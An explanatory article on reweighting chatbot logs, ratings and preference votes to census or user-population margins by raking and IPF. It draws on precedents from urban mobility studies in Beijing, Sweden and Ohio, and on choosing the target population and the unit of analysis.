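# Reweighting chatbot usage logs and user feedback to census margins, and testing the result against a survey

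## Why chatbot data need weights

Weighting is a statistical correction for a sample whose make-up differs from that of the population a researcher wants to describe. For example, if a sample has too few older people, the researcher counts each of them as more than one person, and if it has too many graduates, each graduate counts as less than one. Pollsters routinely weight their samples to match census figures. The records people leave when they use AI chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, are even less representative than poll samples. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) estimate that ChatGPT had reached around 10% of the world's adults by July 2025. These users are not a random sample of adults, and the people whose conversations end up in a dataset are a smaller and even less typical group.

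Researchers work with three kinds of chatbot data. A usage log holds the conversation, usually with a time and sometimes with a rough location, and every user produces one by typing. A rating is a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. A preference vote is a user's choice between two models' answers to the same prompt. Many such votes come from Chatbot Arena, a free public site where people compare models.

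Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT* (which shares its main title with another work), say that chatbot logs influence economists' projections of which occupations AI will reshape, governments' debates over regulation, and the prices and default settings that AI companies choose. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher interviewed by Guo in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, says that people are making highly consequential decisions about AI's benefits and risks on very limited data. Developers also fine-tune models on public logs and build benchmarks from them. They treat ratings as a measure of satisfaction. Preference votes determine a model's place in public rankings, and developers train models on similar comparisons so that the models give more of the answers people choose.

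A chatbot's mix of users can change a finding even when the model behaves the same way with everyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) covers 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 and estimates how often a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Moderate or severe potential for this appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those on software development, which made up roughly 40% of the traffic. A chatbot with fewer programmers among its users would probably show a higher overall rate for that reason alone. The study also applies its 0.076% rate of severe "reality distortion potential" to an imagined chatbot with 100 million conversations a day and gets 76,000 a day, an estimate that is sound only if that chatbot's users resemble Claude's.

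### How a question becomes a data point

If a 60-year-old woman in Recife, Brazil, wonders whether she can take two of her medicines together, her question must pass several filters before a researcher can count it.

To appear in chatbot logs, a person has to be online and comfortable enough there to ask a chatbot a question. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point to lasting divides in infrastructure, literacy, language and gender. People excluded by these divides leave no logs, so weighting can only count other people more heavily in their place.

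Then she has to choose the product under study. A collection of ChatGPT histories will miss her if she asks Gemini or the assistant inside WhatsApp. Different products have different users. In its June report on economic use, Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their usage. Roughly 30% of them worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employment, and only 12% were women. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people with typically feminine first names now account for most ChatGPT usage worldwide. The two gender figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's respondents chose to answer and had at least five sessions in the study window, while OpenAI guesses gender from names. Still, method alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. Coverage can also depend on the user's plan. The figures in OpenAI's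 *Signals individual data* (2026) leave out enterprise accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, so they probably understate business and technical use.

The next filter, and the easiest to overlook, is how often a person uses the chatbot, because a log counts conversations or messages while a census counts people. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A user at the 75th percentile had 193 conversations and one at the 25th had 15, so a conversation picked at random is about thirteen times as likely to come from the first user as from the second.

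Heavy users' logs are a poor substitute for light users' logs because the two groups use chatbots differently. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. People who were active on more days wrote more complex messages, finished more of their tasks and used the chatbot more for professional work. These differences were present from early on, and individual habits barely changed. The differences between activity levels were about ten times as large as the changes within a user's own history, so light users are not just heavy users at an earlier stage.

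Researchers must also be allowed to use her conversation. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes data that run to December 2025. The company excluded users who had opted out of sharing messages for training, users who gave an age under 18, deleted conversations, and accounts it had deactivated or banned. If a woman asks about her medicines and then deletes the chat, it won't be counted in the data on health questions.

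Public datasets are selective too. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) combined three of them, totaling 4.30 million conversations. WildChat gave people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to release what they typed, LMSYS-Chat came from model-comparison pages, and ShareChat gathered conversations that users had made public through a link. The share of political conversations differed several-fold between platforms, and Zu does not treat any of the three as a sample of AI users in general. Pooling datasets does not remove the selection bias. The AI Observatory, which Reuel co-leads, merges 24,521 conversations from seven datasets that researchers had collected with users' consent, and each dataset has its own selection bias.

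Sources disagree even about the direction of the skew in public chatbot datasets. Anthropic, writing about access for outside researchers, says these datasets lean towards casual use, while Hicke and Tomlinson found a high share of proficient "power" users in WildChat. The second description is better supported for WildChat because it rests on a measured comparison with Bing Copilot, though other public datasets may well lean towards casual use. Paying people to share their chat histories also skews the sample. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited all their participants through one crowdwork site and collected histories from one product, yet men were 77% of participants in India and 45% in Brazil. Weights that correct the gender balance in one country would therefore worsen it in the other.

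Last, the user has to click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and users rarely do. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, rated about 200 turns, or 0.6%. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports similar figures for an AI reviewer of research papers, whose users upvoted 1.5% of its comments and downvoted 1.0%. Suppose 70% of the rated turns in a tool like Cider Chat got a thumbs-up. With 99.4% of turns unrated, the ratings alone could only show that the true share of satisfying answers was between 0.4% and 99.8%.

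These filters multiply. For two groups A and B,

records from A ÷ records from B = (people in A ÷ people in B) × r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄ × r₅

where each r is the rate at which A passes a filter divided by the rate for B. (For frequency of use, the rate is the number of conversations per person.) If A has a modest advantage of 1.25 at every filter, it ends up over-represented about threefold, since 1.25 to the fifth power is 3.05. Opposite advantages can also cancel. A dataset may then match the census on gender by luck while the women in it, and the men, are unusual in other ways.

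### What a weight does

Suppose half of adult chatbot users are under 40, but a log of 100 users contains 80 people under 40 and 20 who are 40 or over. Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample, so a younger user gets 0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 0.625 and an older user gets 0.50 ÷ 0.20 = 2.5. After weighting, each group counts as 50 people. If 30% of the younger users and 60% of the older ones ask about health, the overall share who ask about health is 36% in the raw log and 45% after weighting. The weighted figure is right only if the older users in the log are as likely to ask about health as older users outside it, and weighting on age cannot check this.

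Such a log is a convenience sample, meaning data from whoever happened to take part, with no known chance of selection. This makes it hard to weight. In a random survey, a person who had one chance in a thousand of selection stands for a thousand people, so the weight follows from the design. Nobody knows the chance that the question from Recife reaches a dataset, so the researcher has to work backwards from totals for the target population, the group of people the estimate should describe. All adults and all adult chatbot users, for example, are different target populations with different totals.

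Those totals usually come as margins, which are the distributions of single variables, such as the share of adults in each age band. A cell is one combination of categories, such as people under 40 with a degree. Margins do not determine the size of each cell. If half of a population is under 40 and 40% of it has a degree, graduates under 40 could make up anywhere from 0% to 40% of the population. A researcher who knows the size of every cell can weight each one directly, which is called post-stratification.

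To weight the data, the researcher also has to know, or reasonably estimate, which group each user belongs to, and chatbot data often lack that information. WildChat's users are anonymous, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that this leaves their demographic make-up unclear. OpenAI knows users' ages only where they have reported them.

### Where the method comes from

In 1940, the statisticians W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan published a way to work around the missing cells. They considered a table that cross-classified a sample of a population, with exact totals known for the whole population. The sampled table would differ slightly from those totals, so they scaled it to match one margin, then the next, and repeated the process until all the margins matched. This method is called iterative proportional fitting, or IPF. An engineer had published much the same idea for telephone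 traffic in 1937. Survey researchers now call the method raking, and economists call it RAS.

Deming and Stephan believed that their procedure minimised a weighted sum of squared differences from the sampled table, but Stephan later found that it did so only approximately. Ireland and Kullback then identified the quantity it does minimise as a measure of the information that separates the fitted table from the sampled one. In 1975, Csiszár repaired a gap in their proof.

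Deming and Stephan used raking to correct a proper sample whose totals were off by chance. Survey researchers later applied it to harder problems, first to surveys that some people had refused to answer and then to online polls whose respondents had volunteered. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) warns that raking becomes "inconsistent" when its variables do not fully account for who gets into the sample, meaning that the estimate can stay wrong however many respondents the pollster adds.

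Travel modellers also used IPF to build artificial populations, a technique called population synthesis. To simulate who goes where in a city, they wanted a list of all its households with the attributes of each. Census offices do not release such a list, but they do publish totals for small zones and, separately, a small sample of full records without the fine geography. In 1996 Beckman, Baggerly and McKay combined the two. They took the pattern of attributes from the sample records, fitted it to the zone totals by IPF, and drew records from the fitted table until they had a full set of households. Population synthesis is closely related to weighting, because giving a record a weight of 2.5 serves the same purpose as including it two or three times in an artificial city. Cui, Xie and Liu (2018), in *Social media and mobility landscape*, later used the technique to correct social media data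 from Beijing.

### What researchers have tried on AI data

Whether chatbot data can be handled the same way depends on two questions. The first is how to choose the totals and compute the weights when the records are conversations, ratings or votes. The second is whether a log that matches the census on every published total can still give a wrong picture of what people do.

Researchers have tried parts of this on AI data. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) weights a survey of AI users to targets built from published adoption rates and census records. It does not use the general adult population as a target because that would pull the sample towards the profile of non-users. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) applies post-stratification and raking to personas that a language model generated,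 and cautions that differences within cells remain. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) rakes synthetic panels whose demographic shares were off by up to 5.4 percentage points. Raking corrected the shares and moved the average score by 0.15 points under one response format and 0.04 under another. The paper does not count the corrected shares as a validation of the panels.

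None of these works with the logs of real users. Studies that do use such logs have mostly left them unweighted or weighted them to something other than population totals. OpenAI, for example, adjusts its sample to track the total volume of messages, so the results describe ChatGPT's traffic rather than the population. Anthropic's linked survey comes closer because it connects people's usage to their survey answers, but its respondents were all Claude users, so it can't provide an outside check on who uses Claude. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study that weights logs, ratings or votes from a deployed chatbot to population totals and tests the result against an independent survey.

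## A worked precedent from urban mobility

Transport researchers have faced much the same problem with data from phones and social media, and one team worked all the way from raw records to a comparison with a survey. Cui and colleagues wanted to know where people in Beijing live, work and spend their free time, and how far they commute. The city's main travel survey covers all of this, but only once every five years. Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, offered a cheaper and more continuous source because its users could "check in" by attaching a named place to a post. But neither Weibo users nor those who check in are a random sample of Beijing's population.

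The team inferred each user's home and workplace from the check-ins, rebuilt the sample to match the city in age, gender and home area, and compared the result with the travel survey. A chatbot study would follow the same steps by establishing who the users are, weighting them, and testing the weighted figures.

### From check-ins to homes and workplaces

The raw data contained 11.96 million check-ins by 1,670,968 users between March 2011 and September 2013. The researchers first dropped everyone with fewer than 15 check-ins, so the rest of the study described only heavy users. The 161,015 who remained were under 10% of all users but had made 61% of the check-ins.

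None of these users had told the researchers where they lived, so the team made an answer key from 377 people whose homes or workplaces they could label with some confidence. A place counted as a home if the user had checked in there on at least four days, the map listed it as residential, and posts from it contained words such as "dormitory" or "sleep". For workplaces, the team looked for offices, schools and industrial parks, and words such as "overtime".

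They then tuned a set of rules to reproduce these labels as closely as possible. The rules group venues that lie within about 300 metres of each other and keep the groups that a user returns to over a long enough period. A group with many check-ins between 10 pm and 7 am is probably the user's home, and one with many during weekday working hours and few at night is probably the workplace. The median error was 80 metres for homes and 640 metres for workplaces, but a quarter of the workplaces were off by more than 6.5 kilometres. The team measured these errors on the same 377 people it had used to tune the rules, so errors for everyone else may be larger. The rules found homes for 65,450 users and workplaces for 63,399.

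Correcting the sample also required each user's age and gender. Almost everyone had stated a gender on their profile, but only 46% had given an age. The team limited the correction to the more central parts of Beijing and left out one district with little data. Only 24,518 users, about 1.5% of the initial number, had a known age and gender and an identified home in the remaining area.

Each of these cuts is selective. People who publish their age may differ from people who don't, and people who check in twice a year leave too little data to reveal a routine. Chatbot logs would shrink in the same way, since many users never state their age and light users type too little to infer it.

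### Rebuilding the sample

The Weibo users were younger and better educated than the survey respondents, while the gender balance differed by only 4%. To decide which differences to correct, Cui and colleagues tested which characteristics were related to commuting distance. Age and home district were related to it, but gender and education made hardly any difference, so the team left education out of the correction even though the sample was badly skewed on it. This is reasonable for commuting, because a skewed characteristic biases an estimate only if it is related to what is being estimated. It is less safe for leisure trips, which the test did not cover.

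The final constraints were gender, eight age bands, gender and age combined, and home district. The researchers applied them within Beijing's 1,911 small traffic zones and handled commuters and non-commuters separately. They counted anyone without an identifiable workplace as a non-commuter, but found so few that they had to fill the non-commuting population from the whole sample.

To meet the constraints they used simulated annealing, a search method that tries random changes, keeps those that improve the fit, and sometimes accepts a worse one so as not to get stuck. For each zone, the program put together a trial population of Weibo users. It then copied and exchanged people and checked the error after each change:

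total absolute error = Σ |T − E|

T is the survey's count of people in a category in a zone, such as women aged 31 to 33, and E is the count in the trial population. The error reached zero for every constraint. Each copied user kept their own workplace, leisure places and commute, so changing the mix of ages and districts also changed the estimated travel patterns for Beijing.

### Measuring the match with the survey

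The team needed one measure for maps and another for distances. For maps they used cosine similarity. If pᵢ is the share of Weibo users whose home is in zone i and qᵢ is the share of survey respondents whose home is there, then

cosine similarity = Σ pᵢqᵢ ÷ (√Σpᵢ² × √Σqᵢ²)

The result is 1 when the shares are identical in every zone and 0 when no zone contains people from both sources. Zones with large shares dominate it. It also ignores the distance between zones, so a home wrongly placed in the next zone counts as much as one placed across the city. The researchers therefore also measured the distance between the two maps' centres of gravity.

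For commuting they divided distances of up to 120 kilometres into 500 bands, each 0.24 kilometres wide, and computed the coincidence ratio, which shows how far two distributions overlap:

coincidence ratio = Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ) ÷ Σ max(pᵢ, qᵢ)

Suppose there were only three bands, containing 60%, 30% and 10% of Weibo commuters and 30%, 40% and 30% of survey commuters. The smaller shares from each band add up to 70% and the larger shares to 130%, so the ratio is 0.54. The cosine similarity of the same figures is 0.83, so scores on the two measures are not comparable.

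| Comparison with the survey | Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home locations | Cosine similarity | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Workplaces | Cosine similarity | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Entertainment | Cosine similarity | roughly 0.30–0.35 | 0.54 |
| Other activities | Cosine similarity | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Commuting distance | Coincidence ratio | 0.23 | 0.63 |

The most impressive result is for commuting, where the correction cut the share of commuters who would have to move to another distance band for the Weibo and survey distributions to agree from 63% to 23%. This share is (1 − r) ÷ (1 + r), where r is the coincidence ratio. Before the correction, the Weibo data contained far too many people with a commute of zero. Cui and colleagues suspect that many of them were students or people working from home, whom the survey would not have counted as commuters. The correction removed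 much of this excess but left slightly too many commutes of over 3 kilometres.

The paper also gives 0.28 as a starting value for commuting, but that figure covers all the commuters the rules identified. The fairer baseline is 0.23, which covers the 24,518 users included in the correction. The starting values for the maps also seem to come from the larger group, in which case some of the maps' improvement may be due to the change of sample.

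The match score for workplaces stayed at 0.65 after the researchers corrected for age, gender and home district, so the remaining mismatch probably has other causes. The researchers regard 0.65 as a good match and point out that jobs in Beijing cluster in the centre, regardless of who holds them.

Every district scored below the citywide figure of 0.63. Errors in different districts probably cancel out to some extent, and a few hundred people spread over 500 narrow bands produce an uneven distribution. The correction raised overlap in commuting distance from 0.24 to 0.60 in Fengtai but didn't help in Shunyi, one of the newer outer districts, where overlap went from 0.26 to 0.25. The paper attributes the poor results in such districts to varied travel habits and too little data. Too little data can't be the whole explanation, because Shijingshan had the fewest users of any district (714, against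 977 in Shunyi) and its overlap still rose from 0.20 to 0.49.

### Where the precedent falls short

The perfect score for homes is not evidence that the method works, because the target totals came from the same travel survey used as the benchmark. The researchers forced the number of residents in each zone to equal the survey's number, so the two home maps had to agree.

The other scores, for workplaces, leisure places and distances, are more informative because the team did not fit the sample to them. But they are not a fully independent test, since the targets and the benchmark come from the same survey. If the survey had missed migrant workers who live in dormitories, for example, both would lack them, and the comparison would not reveal the omission. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their result can only be as representative as the survey. A chatbot study could take its totals from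 a census and keep a separate survey for the test.

Older people are another weak point. People aged 50 and above have more time for leisure trips, but few of them check in on Weibo, so the program had to copy the same few users many times. If a zone needs 200 residents in this age group and only four such users are available, each appears 50 times. If one of the four spends every evening in a bar, a quarter of the zone's older residents appear to do so. The zone has the right number of older residents, but all the information about them comes from four people. Older people who announced their whereabouts on Weibo in 2012 also may not have been typical of their age group. The paper gives this as one reason leisure destinations improved less than commuting.

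IPF would have had the same difficulty, because it too can only reuse people who are already in the data. It would have given one person a weight of 50 instead of making 50 copies. Cui and colleagues mention IPF only as a simpler alternative, and they chose simulated annealing largely because free software for it was available. Annealing selects whole people and can give a slightly different population on each run, while IPF assigns fractional weights such as 2.5 and gives the same answer every time. The Beijing study is therefore a good model for the order of the steps, but we can't tell from its scores how well IPF would have done.

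### A Swedish study that did use IPF

Tozluoğlu, Liao and Sprei (2024), in *Mobile Phone Application Data for Activity Plan Generation*, used location records that phone apps collected in Sweden between June and December 2019. They identified the homes of over 263,000 people, about 2.6% of the population, and the workplaces of about 67,000 of them. The records contained no ages, genders or incomes. For population totals, the team could use only the numbers of adults and employees in each of 5,984 small statistical zones.

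The team started with inverse probability weighting, in which each person's weight is one divided by their estimated chance of being in the data. If a zone has 1,000 adults and ten of them are in the phone data, each of the ten gets a weight of 100. Iterative proportional fitting (IPF) then adjusted the weights to match the official number of employees without changing the zone's total. Suppose four of the ten have an identified workplace, but half of the zone's adults are employed according to official statistics. The four employees' weights rise to 125 and the other six people's fall to about 83, so that each group represents 500 people. Finally, they capped extreme weights.

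The study's main weakness is how it classified employment. The researchers counted everyone with an identified workplace as employed and everyone else as not employed, but they could identify a workplace for only 26% of people. Someone who goes to an office every day but rarely opens a location-sharing app there would count as not employed. IPF can match the official employment total perfectly even if many individuals are misclassified. Researchers who guess chatbot users' occupations from their conversations would run the same risk.

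The phone records were also too patchy to show a person's full day. Tozluoğlu and colleagues therefore matched each phone user with a similar respondent in the national travel survey and copied the types, order and times of that respondent's activities, but kept the locations from the phone. To validate the result, they compared the frequencies of daily sequences, such as home–work–home, with those in the travel survey and in SySMo, an earlier simulation of Sweden's population that all three authors had helped to build. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance was 0.07 from the survey and 0.12 from SySMo. A simple model that used only the phone data scored 0.41.

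These numbers are weak evidence about the weights. The schedules came from the travel survey, so the method largely guarantees a close match with that survey, as it does for the match of homes in Beijing. SySMo is a model, not a record of what people did. The phone-only model lacked both the borrowed schedules and the weights, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

Trip distance is a harder test because it depends on the locations from the phones. The median trips were reasonably close, at 3.7 kilometres in the weighted model and 4.3 in the survey. The mean was 21.5 kilometres in the model and 12.5 in the survey, and the longest tenth of trips were at least 56 kilometres in the model and 24 in the survey. Travel surveys tend to miss long trips, as Tozluoğlu and colleagues note, so this may explain part of the gap. Bias in the phone data probably contributes too, because American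 researchers have found a similar tilt towards long trips in such data.

### Trips that no weight can restore

*The Promise and Limitations of Locational App Data for Origin-Destination Analysis* (Adler, Bernardin and colleagues, 2018), written for the US Federal Highway Administration, compared two sources of data on travel in Franklin County, Ohio. One was location data that the company Cuebiq gathers from over 100 phone apps. The other was a travel survey that recruited a random sample of households by mail. Participants used an app called rMove, which detected their trips and asked them to check the list every day.

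On one day in April 2017, Cuebiq covered 95,697 devices and the survey covered 222, but the survey recorded each person more completely. Its median gap between location points was 4 seconds, against 147 seconds for Cuebiq, and it recorded 5.3 trips per device, against 4.7. The trips missing from Cuebiq were mostly short, so its data under-represented trips of under 30 minutes and over-represented trips of over 15 kilometres. An app that records locations only occasionally registers the start of a trip late and can miss a short drive entirely.

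The researchers also searched for people who appeared in both sources. In the eight best matches, rMove recorded 5.1 trips per device and Cuebiq recorded 4.1. Eight matches are too few to measure how many trips are lost, but they suggest that Cuebiq misses some trips even for people in its data.

Demographic weights cannot correct this kind of loss. Suppose a woman makes four short trips and one long one, and the app records two of the short trips and the long one. Long trips are 20% of her travel but 33% of her record. A weight of 3 turns the record into six short trips and three long ones, so the long share is still 33%. Bernardin and Sadrsadat write in *Methods for Validation and Expansion of Passively Collected Origin-Destination Data* that demographic methods are important for demographic bias but "cannot address trip length bias". They recommend traffic counts or detailed traces from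 a smartphone survey as additional controls.

Bernardin and Sadrsadat work for RSG, the consultancy that carried out the Ohio comparison, so these two sources are not independent. RSG also weights the household travel survey for Minneapolis–Saint Paul. According to the Metropolitan Council's *Expansion and Weighting*, that survey still had too many public transport users after weighting to census targets, and in 2024 the team added the known number of transit boardings as a target.

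Independent support comes from *Investigating Travel Survey Representativeness* (Fong and Shaw, 2025), a University of Michigan study that reweighted the 2021–2022 round of the same survey using a method closely related to IPF. One group was households of three or more people without children, living in single-family homes in the two central counties. Calibration to census targets brought this group's share of the sample from 28% too low to within 1% of the correct figure, but its average number of cars only went from 0.53 too low to 0.42 too low. For people on low incomes who lived alone in apartments, the average number of cars was about right before calibration and 0.18 too low afterwards. The number of cars was itself one of the weighting targets, but a correct total for an area does not guarantee that the cars belong to the right kinds of household.

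Some phone users, like heavy chatbot users, also produce far more data than others. Den Nijs, Omodei and Sekara (2025), in *Data Bias in Human Mobility is a Universal Phenomenon*, counted how many location points each phone user produced in ten US cities. In New York, 20% of users produced about 60% of the data. The users who produced the most data made far fewer trips in Manhattan than those who produced the least, and considerably more on Staten Island. A map based on all the points therefore mainly shows where the users with the most data go.

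Demographic weights would correct only some of this. In the same study, neighbourhood differences in ethnicity, poverty, education, gender and age explained 37% to 65% of the variation in how much data a neighbourhood's typical resident produced. The pattern also varied by city. In New York, neighbourhoods with many graduates produced up to 7% less data than the median neighbourhood, while in San Antonio they produced up to 25% more. A correction that works in one city could therefore increase the bias in another.

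In chatbot logs, a researcher can keep people with many records from counting more than others by giving each person the same total weight before raking. This does not help if light users are missing, for instance because the researcher set a minimum like the 15 check-ins in Beijing. The weight for women over 60 would then apply only to those who use chatbots often, whose habits differ from those of light users, as Hicke and Tomlinson found.

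Some conversations are also missing for people who are in the log, much like the short trips in Ohio. If a user uses ChatGPT only for long documents and asks her quick questions elsewhere, giving her a higher weight makes the documents count for more but doesn't recover the missing questions. To correct that, the researcher would need outside data on chatbot use itself, like the data traffic counts provide on trips.

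## Choosing the target population, the unit and the margins

Before computing weights, a researcher has to decide whom the estimate should describe. The usual candidates are all adults, adult chatbot users, and the users of one product. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49% use an AI chatbot, 44% use ChatGPT and 6% use Claude. The choice of population can change a figure more than weighting does. In the same survey, 42% of chatbot users said they ask chatbots for medical advice, but they make up only 20% of all adults.

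### All adults or all chatbot users

Census margins describe all adults, but chatbot users are considerably younger as a group. The table below combines Pew's usage rates with each age group's rounded share of the US adult population.

| Age | Share of adults | Use chatbots | Share of chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20% | 66% | 27% |
| 30–49 | 33% | 61% | 41% |
| 50–64 | 24% | 42% | 21% |
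| 65+ | 23% | 23% | 11% |

People aged 65 and over are 23% of adults but only about 11% of chatbot users. Weighting a chatbot log to the census therefore gives this group about twice the influence it should have in a description of chatbot users.

Suppose that 30% of chatbot users under 50 use chatbots to write code, and 10% of older users do. Weighting a log to the last column of the table gives 24%, which is the correct share for chatbot users. Weighting it to the census column gives 21%, which is the share we would see if every adult used chatbots and the new users behaved like today's users of the same age. The share of all adults who write code with a chatbot is 12%, because adults who don't use chatbots count as zeros.

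Census margins suit an estimate about all adults as long as the data include non-users, as a survey of the general public does. A log contains only users, so to describe all adults from it, the researcher can estimate the share of users in each age group who are coders, multiply it by that group's rate of chatbot use, and weight the age groups to the census.

The same arithmetic works for the users of one product if a survey includes enough of them. It would work for ChatGPT in the United States but would be shaky for Claude, because Pew asked only half its sample about Claude, and 6% of those 2,555 people is about 150 users.

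### Building margins for chatbot users

No census counts chatbot users, so someone has to construct their margins. Jennifer Zou did this in July 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, a survey of 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. She started from N(a, e), the number of adults in age band a and education band e, which she took from the Census Bureau's 2024 American Community Survey. Pew publishes adoption rates by age and by education, but her calculation needed a rate r(a, e) for each combination of the two. She used IPF to find a set of rates that agrees with both published series. The make-up of the AI-using population on any characteristic x is then

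π(x) ∝ Σ N(a, e) × r(a, e) × Pr(x | a, e)

where Pr(x | a, e) is the share of adults in a cell who have the characteristic, the sum runs over all the cells, and ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 100%.

Imagine 100 adults, half of them under 50, with 40% of each age group holding a degree. Surveys show that 60% of the younger adults and 40% of the older ones use chatbots, as do 65% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates. IPF can start with half of every cell using chatbots. Matching the age rates raises the younger cells to 60% and lowers the older ones to 40%. Matching the education rates then multiplies the graduate cells by 1.3 and the non-graduate cells by 0.8.

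| Cell | Adults | Adoption rate | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, degree | 20 | 78% | 15.6 |
| Under 50, no degree | 30 | 48% | 14.4 |
| 50 and over, degree | 20 | 52% | 10.4 |
| 50 and over, no degree | 30 | 32% | 9.6 |

Both sets of rates now hold. Graduates under 50 are 20% of the adults but 31% of the 50 users, so their target share in a sample of users is 31%. With real data, where age and education are related, the procedure needs several rounds.

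When IPF starts from equal rates, it assumes that a degree raises adoption by the same factor at every age, and the published figures aren't enough to test this. Repeated multiplication can also push a cell's fitted rate above 100% once adoption is high. A researcher can prevent this by fitting users and non-users together in one table.

The last term of the formula makes the stronger assumption that users and non-users in the same cell are alike on x. This holds by definition for age and education, which define the cells, but it is doubtful for income. A high earner may be more likely to use AI than a low earner of the same age and education. Zou tried inferring income and employment margins this way but decided not to use them in her main results. Pew's 2026 survey has now measured chatbot use by income, at 41% of lower-income adults and 66% of upper-income adults.

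Her default weights use only age and education. Their design effect, the factor by which unequal weights inflate an estimate's variance, is 1.1, so her 1,999 respondents give about as much information as 1,800 equally weighted ones. A second set adds industry, for which she multiplied each sector's rate of generative AI use by its share of the workforce. Its design effect is 1.5, so the effective sample is about 1,300.

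For comparison, Zou also weighted the sample to the general adult population. This lowered the share of users whose main assistant is ChatGPT from 58% to 52% and raised Gemini's share from 25% to 31%. The design effect rose to 3.2. She concludes that the choice of target population matters far more than how the weighting is done.

Her numbers support this, though less strongly than they seem to. Only 72 of her respondents were 65 or over, so the census-based weights rely heavily on a few people, and part of the six-point shift could be noise. Her default estimates are close to the unweighted ones, as she points out, but this is no evidence that either set is right, because a design effect of 1.1 means that the weights hardly change the sample.

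Zou recruited her respondents through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. This is a convenience sample that she weighted afterwards, although she calls it representative, and people who do paid online studies may use AI differently from others of the same age and education. She also works for Profound, a company with a commercial interest in the AI market. That is a good reason to want an independent check of her rankings of AI products, but it matters little for the formula, which anyone can recompute from public data.

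Her survey also shows the limits of these margins when the log comes from one product. Claude was the main assistant for 7% of users overall but for 33% of those who use AI for coding. A log of Claude conversations would probably contain too much code even after a researcher matched its users to all chatbot users on age and education.

### Messages, conversations or people

A share of messages, a share of conversations and a share of people are different quantities. In a log of ten people, suppose one is a programmer with 20 conversations of ten messages each, all about code. The other nine each have one conversation about their health and one about cooking, with two messages in each.

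| Measure of health use | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages | 18 ÷ 236 | 8% |
| Share of conversations | 9 ÷ 38 | 24% |
| Average share of a person's conversations | (9 × 50% + 1 × 0%) ÷ 10 | 45% |
| Share of people who ask about health at all | 9 ÷ 10 | 90% |

All four are correct. A company planning its computing capacity needs the share of messages, while a health ministry that wants to know how many people consult a chatbot needs the share of people. Problems arise when a reader mistakes one share for the other.

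Real data show gaps just as large. Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues (2026), in *From Information to Delegation*, analysed ChatGPT and Gemini histories that 2,499 people in the United States and 3,805 in India had shared for payment. They split long sessions into single-topic pieces. In the United States, 5.1% of the pieces were about financial services, but 50.0% of users had at least one such piece over the three months. In India the figures were 6.3% and 44.3%. India therefore has the higher share of pieces about finance, even though a larger share of users in the United States discussed it.

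The share of people who ever do something also depends on how much of their activity the researcher can see. In the American data, 53.4% of ChatGPT users but 26.2% of Gemini users had discussed financial services, even though finance made up a slightly larger share of the Gemini conversations. The Gemini histories were much smaller in total, so Gemini users probably had fewer chances to discuss it. Researchers comparing these shares across products should use the same period and allow for differences in activity.

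OpenAI's publications use several units. For Signals, its public data on ChatGPT use, OpenAI samples messages at random, so a conversation with 50 messages is 50 times as likely to contribute as one with a single message. For its earlier research paper, it sampled conversations first and then one message from each, which gave long and short conversations the same chance. OpenAI warns that the reported shares differ for this reason. Its article on how adoption has expanded uses people as the unit and defines a user as any adult who was active in the seven days before the month began. A researcher can't combine figures from these three publications in one series without first allowing for the different units.

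Chatbot users differ so much in how often they use chatbots that the choice of unit matters in almost any log. According to Pew Research Center, 33% of American chatbot users use one several times a day or almost constantly, while 31% do so less often than several times a week.

To describe the average person, a researcher should weight people first and then divide each person's weight among their conversations. The data start with one row per person, and raking gives person i a weight Wᵢ. If that person has nᵢ conversations, each of them gets a weight of Wᵢ ÷ nᵢ. The estimated share for a topic is then

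Σ Wᵢ yᵢ ÷ Σ Wᵢ

where yᵢ is the share of person i's conversations on that topic. Suppose the programmer from the example has a weight of 0.6 and one of the other people has a weight of 1.5. Each of the programmer's 20 conversations then counts as 0.03, and each of the other person's two conversations counts as 0.75.

To estimate the target population's total traffic, the researcher does not divide each person's weight by their number of conversations. Every conversation then carries the full weight of the person who had it, so the programmer's conversations count as 12 and the other person's as 3. Both estimates need correct weights for people. Raking messages to census margins produces neither estimate, because each age group's messages then add up to that group's share of the population, but the group's heaviest users still supply most of them. The same formulas apply to messages, with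 nᵢ as the number of messages.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) add one more level of averaging in their study of Bing Copilot. They average a person's conversations within each day, then the person's active days, and then the people. A day with 20 conversations therefore counts as much as a day with one, which keeps one busy day from dominating that person's average. They also sampled about 250 people for each number of active days, so people with many active days are over-represented. This suits their comparison of light and heavy users, but an overall average would need weights to restore each activity level to its true share of users.

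### What each source records about its users

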